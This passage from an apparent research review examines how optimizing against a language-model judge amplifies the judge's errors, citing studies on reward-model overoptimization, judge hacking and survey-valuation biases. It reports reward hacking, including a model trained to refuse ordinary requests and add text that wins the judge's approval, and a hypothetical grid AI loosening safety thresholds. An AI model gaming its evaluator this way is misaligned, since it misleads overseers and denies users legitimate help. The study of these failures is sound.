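| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Both kinds of amplification occur, as the chosen option's error grows from 1.09 to 2.29 and the loss doubles. A stronger search still gives better results because the chosen option's true value also doubles. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same fraction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They note that if this were the only kind of error, true value would always rise with the score. In their experiments true value eventually fell, so another kind of error must also have been present.

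The formula is fairly accurate in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever of four rewrites scored best on a small test. They also scored every rewrite on 600 other questions. When the test had 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across test sizes and settings, the formula predicted this share with an average error of about 6 percentage points. It predicted too large a share where a few rewrites were disastrous, which makes the distribution of true effects unlike a bell curve. The noise in this study came from using small tests with correct answers, but the arithmetic would be the same for a judge's opinions.

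*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also found larger gains from a wider search. A judge model picked the best of several responses to each question. On average, its picks beat a single response by 7.8 points when it chose from 4 responses and by 17.2 points when it chose from 40. The second gain is 2.2 times the first, and the bell-curve model predicts 2.1. However, the results were graded by a larger relative of one of the two judges, and any error that the judge and the grader shared would count as a gain. The search was also very small, with at most 40 candidates.

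Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a judge can support. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the judge learns about them from *M* comparisons between pairs. They prove that

real gain ≤ *σ* √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, and *K* measures the strength of the search. When the optimizer picks the best of many candidates, *K* is roughly 1 less than the logarithm of the number of candidates. Once *K* exceeds the term that contains *M*, searching harder cannot raise the ceiling on real gains. More data raises it, but so slowly that a developer would have to go from a thousand comparisons to roughly a trillion to double it.

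Aouad and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, each used to choose from up to 8,192 answers. They used a larger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true value. The highest real gain followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

Even when a judge's errors are well-behaved noise, searching over more options can do harm if the planner could instead do nothing. Suppose every available change would make the world worse by 1, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1. A planner that considers one change will mistake it for an improvement 16% of the time. A planner that considers ten and picks the most promising will accept a harmful change 82% of the time. Hu and Tang prove that a system that repeats this process, with a fresh test each time, gets steadily worse while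 every step looks like an improvement.

### Rare, very large errors

When errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that they hardly matter. Suppose instead that the judge is exactly right about 999 outcomes in 1,000 but hugely overrates the other one. Suppose also that these errors vary so much in size that true value barely affects which overrated outcome scores highest. As before, true values have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 outcomes then has an average true value of 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 has an average of 2.3. A set of 1,000 probably includes at least one overrated outcome, and the average falls to 1.2. A set of 10,000 almost certainly includes one, and the chosen outcome is no better on average than one picked at random.

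A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two unrelated heavy-tailed quantities have a huge sum, usually only one of them is huge. If a score is the sum of true value and error, and the errors have a much heavier tail, a huge score therefore indicates a huge error and is almost no evidence about true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result of this kind. As the required score rises, the average true value of the outcomes that qualify falls back to the average of all outcomes. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves nothing. If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to value, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

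El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that optimization can also do active harm. If errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than true value, then among the highest-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to have lower value. Their rule of thumb is that if scores and values have a correlation of 0.9, one should be no more selective than picking from the top half. Picking safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. An optimizer that picks one outcome from a million would need a far more accurate judge, at least if the judge's errors have this heavier tail.

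It isn't clear that reward models' errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light tails, although one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that one of the models would score highly and found only modest rewards. But they warn that future reward models could have heavier tails, and that errors in practice are probably related to true value, whereas their reassuring theorems assume the two are independent.

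A score with upper and lower limits, such as a mark out of ten, rules out this failure because its errors are limited too, though it stops distinguishing between very good outcomes. Dollar values inferred from votes or choices have no such limits, because they are calculated by dividing by the estimated weight on price. If that weight can come out close to zero, as it did in the hotel study, the errors follow a power law. Converting a judge's scores to dollars therefore gives them a meaningful unit but also exposes them to the errors that a maximiser exploits most easily.

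### Errors in unfamiliar outcomes

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In regressional Goodhart, as in the optimizer's curse, selection exposes existing errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A developer can predict this problem by measuring the errors in a random sample of outcomes, and can lower high scores to compensate.

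In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to outcomes unlike those on which anyone checked the measure, so testing the measure on a random sample does not reveal the errors. Sometimes the measure is a simplification that works only within the familiar range, as with the two judges who agreed about ordinary lifespans but not about a 900-year life. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge can handle and the gauge reads too low. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolating within one's data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond it.

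Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it normally indicates. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine an AI system that manages an electricity grid to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a disastrous blackout. A judge model given a summary of the outage figures would rate the result as good.

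In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends, for example by writing a report designed to mislead the judge. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments, which were much weaker than today's, were not capable of this, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

Extremal errors are hard to remove because the usual checks can't detect them. Suppose a developer finds that a judge overrates long answers and subtracts a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed sample of answers can show whether the penalty removed the bias, pushed the optimizer towards a different bias or overcorrected. This is true even if the developer knows the true value of every answer in the sample. The developer has to examine the answers the optimizer produces with the penalty in place, and track other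 possible biases in them. That is feasible for chatbot answers, but for plans that reshape the world it would mean carrying them out first.

Marklund and colleagues make the most pessimistic claim. They ask when a very capable optimizer does worse than a system that knows nothing and acts more or less at random. They consider scores that depend only on the outcome, not on how it came about, as Barnett's would. They prove that such a score must contain a minimum amount of information about true values to be safe. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes one would have to list before reaching an attainable one. They suggest the list might have millions or billions of entries.

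However, their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This isn't true of a language model, which can judge a rescue it has never read about. They also consider groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the list would stay almost as long. But this argument assumes that if one outcome in a group is out of reach, they all are. A capable planner could probably reach at least one outcome in a broad group, such as all the futures in which nobody dies of malaria, so much less information would be needed. The theorem shows how badly things can go if a judge can't generalise to unfamiliar outcomes, but how well language models generalise is an empirical question.

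### Why surveys are less exposed

A contingent valuation survey usually produces one number for one decision. If the estimate for the *Exxon Valdez* spill was 50% too high, a damage claim based on it would also have been 50% too high, but selection did not make the error larger.

Agencies that use such numbers to compare projects face the optimizer's curse, but with three to ten projects of similar value, the expected disappointment is only about 0.9 to 1.5 times the standard deviation of the errors. Searching through a million options raises it to about 4.9 standard deviations if the errors follow a bell curve, and if they are heavy-tailed there may be no useful limit. Survey designers also don't search for the scenario that gets the most yes votes. The closest case is a lawsuit, where each side can hire its own economists and choose which results to present.

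## Experiments that trained models on model verdicts

Gao and colleagues could watch true value fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because they had chosen the truth themselves. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimized answers against a proxy, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For a search that picks the best of many candidates, the true score followed

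true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model normally writes, *α* is the initial rate of gain, and *β* is how quickly the damage builds up. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Because *d* grows very slowly with the number of candidates, a search that peaked at 100 candidates would lose all its gain only at about five million. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve. Larger proxies led to higher peaks, but making the trained model larger hardly changed how far the proxy overrated it. Studies from 2026 find the same rise and fall with language models as judges, though in some of them true quality never rises.

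### A doubt about former capitals

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is the most direct test of whether training enlarges a judge's bias. Yue and Vance trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A grader accepted or rejected each answer. In some runs the grader was the answer key, and in others it was a judge model that couldn't see the correct answer. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Across 814 training runs, Yue and Vance varied the grader and its strictness, and sometimes set verdicts by hand. Each run trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on others.

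At their ordinary settings, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and the models learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, in some runs until they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, one judge, Qwen3.5 9B, accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be right, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%.

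Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but this judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it could name before, including those of the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, but only 1% of present-day capitals. Training had not erased the answers, since Llama named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The judge's strictness explains part of the loss, because Llama models that learned equal caution from random rejections refused half of the former capitals.

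To check that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied the rejections the judge made at a more lenient setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals in the test when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. When they used a copy of a stricter judge's verdicts, the figures were 31% and 97%, and four rejections were enough to reach 85%.

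The bias grew in Llama. At the strictest setting, the trained models refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that their own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained on that judge's verdicts refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones, which is close to always refusing the first group and never the second.

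But training could also reduce a bias, and it exaggerated differences between categories more reliably than it increased the bias against any one category. At the lenient setting, the same judge rejected 44% of the former capitals, while Llama refused only 7%. Qwen refused 31% to 58% of the former capitals that its judges would have accepted at the strictest setting, but in seven of eight comparisons it refused former capitals less often overall than the judge rejected them.

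The judges changed which questions the models refused but had little effect on how many, so a developer who watched only the totals would miss the loss. Per 100 new questions, models trained on strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered correctly, while those trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. Using a majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges mostly rejected the same answers. Qwen still refused 85% of the questions about former capitals, and Llama refused 95%. Llama also lost a second category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". It refused 83% of the ones it had previously answered confidently and correctly, compared with 42% after training with random rejections.

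However, models refused none of the capitals they knew when they were trained on the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, or of a judge that could see the correct answer and kept its ordinary setting. Yue and Vance also trained a model without a judge, rewarding it for the answer that at least 20 of its 32 earlier attempts agreed on. On average, this worked about as well as using the answer key, but the model lost about a tenth of the former capitals. For questions of value, this method would only reward a model for repeating what it already tends to answer, including its biases.

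### Which errors spread

Yue and Vance distinguish errors about single answers from doubts about a kind of question. Errors about single answers mostly did not carry over to new questions. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, because the models had memorised the rewarded mistakes one question at a time. Correct verdicts carried over just as little, and even graders that knew the answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than the model's own vote did.

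The effects of training spread to new questions when they depended on something the model could detect in the question or in the form of its own reply. When a grader rewarded long answers, about two thirds of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones.

By this test, scope neglect looks like a doubt about a kind. A judge that scores rescuing 200,000 birds barely above rescuing 2,000 will probably make a similar mistake about lakes and road injuries. Because the descriptions state the quantity, a model trained on the judge's scores could learn that quantity hardly matters and apply that lesson to goods the judge never scored. If the model also rounded as Llama did, it could turn a weak response to quantity into no response. This is an inference, and the analogy is imperfect because Yue and Vance's models could only answer or refuse, whereas a response to quantity can take any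 strength.

Framing effects can produce both kinds of error. A judge's preference for vivid descriptions, or for whichever option comes last, resembles a taste for long answers and should spread to the trained model's answers to new questions. If an odd phrase happens to raise one plan's score, that error should stay with that plan. But errors about single answers stay local only because the trained model answers new questions without the judge. A planner that consults the judge about every option will meet new errors of this kind each time, so it still faces the optimizer's curse.

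Yue and Vance tried to set up a similar test with open-ended requests. The judges' rejections of harmless replies didn't cluster in any category, so the judges had no blind spot that training could pass on, and Yue and Vance didn't train any models.

### Convincing mistakes

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts. In the main experiment, Qwen3 4B wrote four answers to each grade-school maths problem, judged them without seeing the correct answer, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou used the correct answers only to check accuracy. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to test problems, up from 72%, but only 20% were right, compared with 21% before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate.

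Other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. In one run, a panel of three models from different companies accepted 55% of them, even though all three models had to agree. Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%.

The score can exceed the truth only where the model makes mistakes, so

judge's acceptance rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

Zhou had told the model to answer without reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20% and left a lot of room for the judge's score to inflate. When models could reason, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap between score and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model was 89% truthful, the judge slightly underrated it. In a repeat with Gemma 3 12B, the score inflated in three of five runs but not in the other two, apparently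 by chance.

This kind of failure can also happen without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and selected the ones the judge accepted. With one candidate, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that worked. With 16, the gap was 59 points, and the share that worked had risen only from 27% to 29%. Selecting programs this way is closer than training to how a planner would search for outcomes a judge will approve of.

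In maths, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before considering the model's, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. Zhou also tried a training reward in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the check. The remedy needs a question that the judge can answer independently, so it doesn't work for rating outcomes, which the judge has to see first.

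### Better judges and stronger optimizers

Barnett's critics worried about an optimizer that becomes more capable than its judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether how quickly and how far a model exploits its judge depends on the gap in ability between them or on the judge's own quality. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, pairing them with eight judges in 12 combinations.

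Judges came to accept more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but no combination raised average accuracy on test problems by more than 4 points. With one small judge, OLMo 2 1B, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were less prone to this (correlation −0.69), but even the best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

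Wang had chosen in advance two comparisons of how quickly judges failed, and both went against the gap explanation. In one, the judge with the larger lead over the model it was training failed 3.5 times sooner. But Wang acknowledges that 12 combinations of judge and model are too few to separate the two explanations. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, and the one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an optimizer far more capable than its judge.

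In a control run that rewarded correct answers directly, Wang found that the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller model showed no clear gain. The smaller model might therefore have failed to improve under any reward, though that wouldn't explain why its accuracy collapsed under some judges.

### Judges with written criteria

Rubrics should make a judge's task easier by breaking it into specific checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can still go wrong. The judge may misapply the criteria, or the criteria may leave out something important.

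One study trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models applied the same rubrics as a check. At regular intervals, the study measured exploitation as the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the judge that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under GPT-4o mini but stayed between 15% and 21% under GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other model improved until the end of training. Exploitation grew about as much when GPT-4o mini judged larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which fits what Gao and colleagues found about the size of the trained model.

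The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts, but without them it preferred the untrained model's on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. As in Yudkowsky's burning-building story, the target left out much of what mattered. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding.

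Barnett's judge is supposed to avoid this because it needs no list, which makes it more like the panel without rubrics. But Mahmoud and colleagues used that panel only to check finished answers, so we don't know how reliable its verdicts would be if a model were trained to get good ones.

Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into true value, bias and noise, introduced the bias themselves by giving a bonus to answers with a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3 4B on the combined score, and in six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 training steps. In the worst case, a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

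In the other two settings the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance. Where it did exploit the bonus, it tended to start sooner if the feature was already correlated with good answers. This matters for framing effects because vivid writing is probably common in good answers, so a judge's bias toward it could be among the first that optimization exploits.

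### When the check fails too

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers usually check the training judge against a stronger one. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers grade the same answers with both judges every 20 training steps and track the difference. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount adds a constant to this difference, so only a growing difference suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. The method works only if the answers don't mislead both judges.

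In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, then trained chat models to get high scores from the smaller judges. When the judges gave a score immediately, most of the chat models eventually got top scores from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

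A model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring, earned rising scores from GPT-OSS-120B by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to approve of the refusal. Those scores had made reasoning judges seem much better until the researchers read the model's outputs. They found the same tactic consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected, and rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not help. GPT-4.1, also a much larger model, shared the weakness. When it judged a separate creative-writing benchmark, the Llama-based model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

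Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted how each would fail. On a fixed set of answers, a judge that used rubrics but didn't reason scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, and a judge that reasoned scored 89.3. Yet training against the first judge produced a failure that GPT-OSS-120B detected, while training against the second produced one that it rewarded. The consistency tests for judge models based on economists' methods also use fixed sets of questions, so a judge could pass them all and still fail when used for training.

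### Moral verdicts in games

Most of these experiments use maths, trivia or medical questions, and the rest score chat answers against a model the researchers chose as the standard. Experiments that maximise a model's judgment of how good an outcome is are hard to find. The closest are older experiments that used moral verdicts to steer agents through text adventure games.

The best documented of these experiments is in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021). Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated the source code of 25 games to record when an action was harmful and how serious the harm was. They then added a small language model, trained to recognise immoral behaviour, to an agent that was learning to score points. If the model's immorality score for an action passed a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of that action's value, which in effect banned it.

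The agent's average harm score fell from 3.13 to 1.90 per game, while its progress barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64% of the available points. The language model's verdicts were therefore useful, even though it was right on only 63% of a set of hard moral questions. With perfect labels in place of the model, harm fell to 0.13. However, the agents were very weak optimizers and rarely got far enough into a game to find unusual ways around the ban.

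Hendrycks and colleagues also tried versions closer to Barnett's proposal, but these did less well. When they subtracted a penalty proportional to the immorality score, without a threshold, harm was 2.42 and progress fell to 3.08%, because small errors in the score affected every choice. When they put a fixed penalty for immoral actions into the training reward, harm was 2.15. Another version used a model that estimated how pleasant a situation would be. This was the closest any of these experiments came to judging outcomes, but they used the score only to ban actions below a cutoff. Harm was 2.44, although the agent committed fewer of the most serious acts than under the ordinary ban.

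*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a similar agent that Pan and colleagues built in 2023. A language model predicted how immoral, harmful to others' wellbeing or power-seeking each action was, and the agent lowered its estimate of an action's value if the prediction passed a threshold. Here too, the agent's goal came from the game, and the verdicts were used to mark actions to avoid. Once an action is below the threshold, this kind of agent gains nothing by pushing the judge's score further, whereas Barnett's optimizer always gains by doing so.

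Researchers could test the missing case by combining two of these designs. They could define the true value of outcomes in a simulated world, as Gao and colleagues did for the quality of answers, and build a known degree of scope neglect into the judge, as Wang and colleagues did with a bias toward self-praise. After training a model on the judge's scores, they could measure whether the model responds to quantity more weakly than the judge does, and whether the weaker response extends to goods the judge never scored.

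## Whether the distortions are errors or values

A researcher who builds scope neglect into a simulated judge can measure exactly how much damage it does, because the researcher also chose the true values. No one has set a true value for real birds, so before a developer corrects a judge for responding weakly to the number of birds, someone has to decide how strong the response should be. Economists disagree about whether the people they survey have true values at all.

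### A stable value behind the answer

Hanemann (1994), in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*, defended surveys on the grounds that people have a demand for public goods even where no market reveals it. If so, a survey measures a demand that already exists, and distorted answers come from flaws in the survey, which better sampling, clearer questions and a referendum format can reduce.

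In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) made the same case with two more decades of evidence. The questionnaire for the *Exxon Valdez* study ran to 39 pages, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs. In Carson's two large surveys from 1994, people offered nearly twice as much for the larger good. In the few cases where a survey's wording closely matched a real ballot measure, its results came close to the actual vote.

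Carson also defended the people in the bird survey, and thought many professional ecologists would have given equally flat answers because the percentages were all small. Hanemann later repeated the survey, telling one group that the deaths were 1% of the population and another that they were 10%. The second group offered significantly more. This suggests that at least some of the original respondents cared about the health of the bird population and had not ignored the numbers.

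Carson's other defence, that many of the oddities in survey answers also occur in markets, helps the proposal less. In one experiment, students failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they bought regularly. This counters the complaint that surveys are worse than shopping, but it also gives us reason to doubt that a stable value lies behind either. An economist who only wants to predict a vote can ignore this problem, but it matters for Barnett's optimizer, which would treat the answers as a measure of what is good.

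### Values made by the question

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, thought the failures came from "an absence of preferences", which better survey methods could not fix. Hausman had been the more hopeful of the two, but after nearly two more decades of research he concluded, in *Contingent Valuation* (2012), that respondents were often "inventing their answers on the fly". Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, disputed this, though they argued only that the debate was still open.

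In psychology, Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argued that people often form a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. They may have had no preference before they were asked.

In an experiment on road safety, people chose between two programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same options with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. If people already know how they value lives against money, the two methods should give the same answer, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale do when comparing two objects that already have a weight. In another experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the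 computer.

A preference formed on the spot can still look orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random draw could make them buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The top fifth offered $26 for the trackball, more than the bottom fifth offered for the keyboard, so someone comparing prices between the two groups could rank the products in the wrong order.

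The effect didn't depend on money. In another of their experiments, people decided how long they would listen to an unpleasant noise to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would accept 82 seconds on average, and those who had first considered three minutes would accept 162. Both groups accepted more noise to avoid a larger drink. Changing the arbitrary first question roughly doubled the amount of noise people would accept to avoid the drink, without making anyone's answers look inconsistent.

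A judge model could pass most consistency tests in the same way. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked goods at random within their budgets would still buy less of a good when its price rose. Demand that falls as price rises, the most basic test in the water-quality study, is therefore weak evidence that the answers reflect a settled value.

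Later experiments found smaller effects. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.29 between the anchor and the stated value. For openly random anchors, the correlation was about 0.2, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the business students. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* reports very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. However, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, argue that one published failure to replicate the original result was consistent with it.

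Li and colleagues found by far their largest correlation, above 0.8, in the survey of museum visitors about seabirds and oil spills. They treat it as an extreme outlier, so it can't establish much. But it is what Slovic's account predicts, because people have often bought keyboards but have never paid to save 50,000 seabirds. People also have little experience buying most of what Barnett's judge would score.

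If the question helps to create the value, a developer cannot uncover an existing value by removing the question's influence. Slovic's colleagues concluded that survey designers should see themselves as architects who help people build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who dig one up. By the same reasoning, whoever writes the judge model's prompt helps decide what is good.

### Answers that nobody may overrule

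One could also accept the answers as they stand. In a forum discussion of the bird survey, a commenter objected to calling its result a bias, because each person answered only one of the three questions. One person's answers to all three might be irrational taken together, but if someone's only answer is $80 to save 2,000 birds, it is hard to say what they should have offered instead.

The commenter also disputed that value should rise in proportion to the number of birds. If saving 2,000 birds is worth $80, each bird is worth 4 cents, so a respondent would have to value all the world's birds at $2 billion, even on a low estimate of 50 billion birds. If the respondent would instead give $10,000 to save every bird on Earth, then saving 200,000 birds would be worth 4 cents.

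Carson comes close to this view, writing that an economist has to decide at some point whether to respect the trade-offs people make in a setting designed for careful decisions. People who give the same value to different quantities may actually value them equally. More can even be worse, as when people welcome a few more wolves but not a great many.

This argument is persuasive about how a household spends its own money. It is much less persuasive for a judge model, because the same model answers all three questions and the optimizer uses all the answers at once. Those answers can contradict each other even if none is wrong on its own. The case for deference also depends on the answer being somebody's preference. A model's tendency to pick the last option or say "no" doesn't express what any person wants, so a developer who corrects it isn't overriding anyone's preference. Scope neglect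 is harder to dismiss because people show it too.

### Why more observations don't settle it

It might seem that enough data on what people do would reveal which of their answers are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it would not. They imagine a machine that already knows what a person would do in every situation. The machine still has to divide that behaviour into what the person wants and how well they pursue it:

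*p*(*R*) = *π*

Here *π* is the behaviour, *R* scores how much the person wants each result, and *p* is the planner, the person's way of turning wants into actions, including biases. For any *R*, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour.

Answers that stay flat as the number of birds grows are consistent with a person who values every bird equally but loses track of large numbers. They are also consistent with a person who understands the numbers but cares mainly that some rescue takes place, and even with someone who wants the birds to drown but always acts against their own goals.

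Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help identify what a person wants, at least if simplicity is measured by the length of a computer program in any reasonable language. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the explanation that the person hates birds is about as simple as the explanation that they love them. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd in other ways, such as that the person wants nothing and merely acts, or that every action is exactly what the person wanted, so nobody ever makes a mistake. The explanation most of us would accept is probably more complicated than these, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

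They conclude that a machine can't learn what counts as a mistake from observation alone and needs assumptions about it, which they call normative assumptions. People's opinions about which of their own answers were mistaken are the obvious source of these assumptions, but those opinions are unstable too. In a 1974 experiment, participants disagreed about which of two choices was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

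People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share many assumptions about what counts as an error. A language model has presumably picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, which makes it better placed to tell errors from values than a machine that only observes behaviour. But a developer who relies on this has to trust what people say about mistakes more than what they say about the value of birds, and that is itself a normative assumption.

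### Two meanings of "human values"

Barnett and the MIRI researchers seem to have made different assumptions of this kind. One participant in their debate thought the two sides misunderstood each other because they meant different things by "human values". In this participant's view, Barnett and most of the commenters meant what one learns by asking people what they value or would do, while MIRI meant what people would conclude after long, idealized reflection, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The participant doubted that the second idea was coherent.

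*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute.

If the target is what ordinary people would say, scope neglect belongs in the value function. A faithful judge should value 200,000 birds only slightly more than 2,000 when it considers them separately, and making it more sensitive to the number would make it less accurate. Barnett's human-level standard has this implication. It also leaves the function incomplete, because people's answers depend on how the question is asked. A judge that matched them perfectly would favour the programme that saved more lives in one question format and the cheaper programme in the other.

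If the target is what people would endorse on reflection, even a model that predicted their answers perfectly would be the wrong value function, because it would reproduce their flat answers too. The participant who drew the distinction thought that working out reflective values would require new moral ideas and arguments, and would be about as hard as original work in science, which put it far beyond GPT-4. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but developers still have no known correct answers against which to check a model's moral conclusions.

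Barnett partly accepted the distinction, replying that a fully autonomous superintelligence might need the reflective kind of values, but a system built for a limited task needs much less. To cure cancer safely, for example, it has to understand that killing the patients doesn't count as a cure. That is fair, and GPT-4 understood that. But a system that has to choose between a cheap treatment for a thousand patients and an expensive one for a million still needs to know how much the larger number should matter.

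### The adviser's standard

Some distortions are errors whichever target we choose. A person who would pay less for a larger clean-up than for a smaller one that it includes may have trouble with the question, but an adviser who recommends this has made a mistake. This is why Alexander and Kling had their models act as advisers, and the reasoning applies well beyond water quality. We can recognize the mistake without knowing what clean water is worth to the household, as long as we know the household would rather have more of it.

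Barnett's judge is an adviser in this sense, since it has no interests at stake and somebody else lives with the result. Failures of dominance, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigning a lower value to the whole region than to the local watershed inside it, are therefore errors. The exception is when someone can show that the larger option is worse in some respect, as with the wolves.

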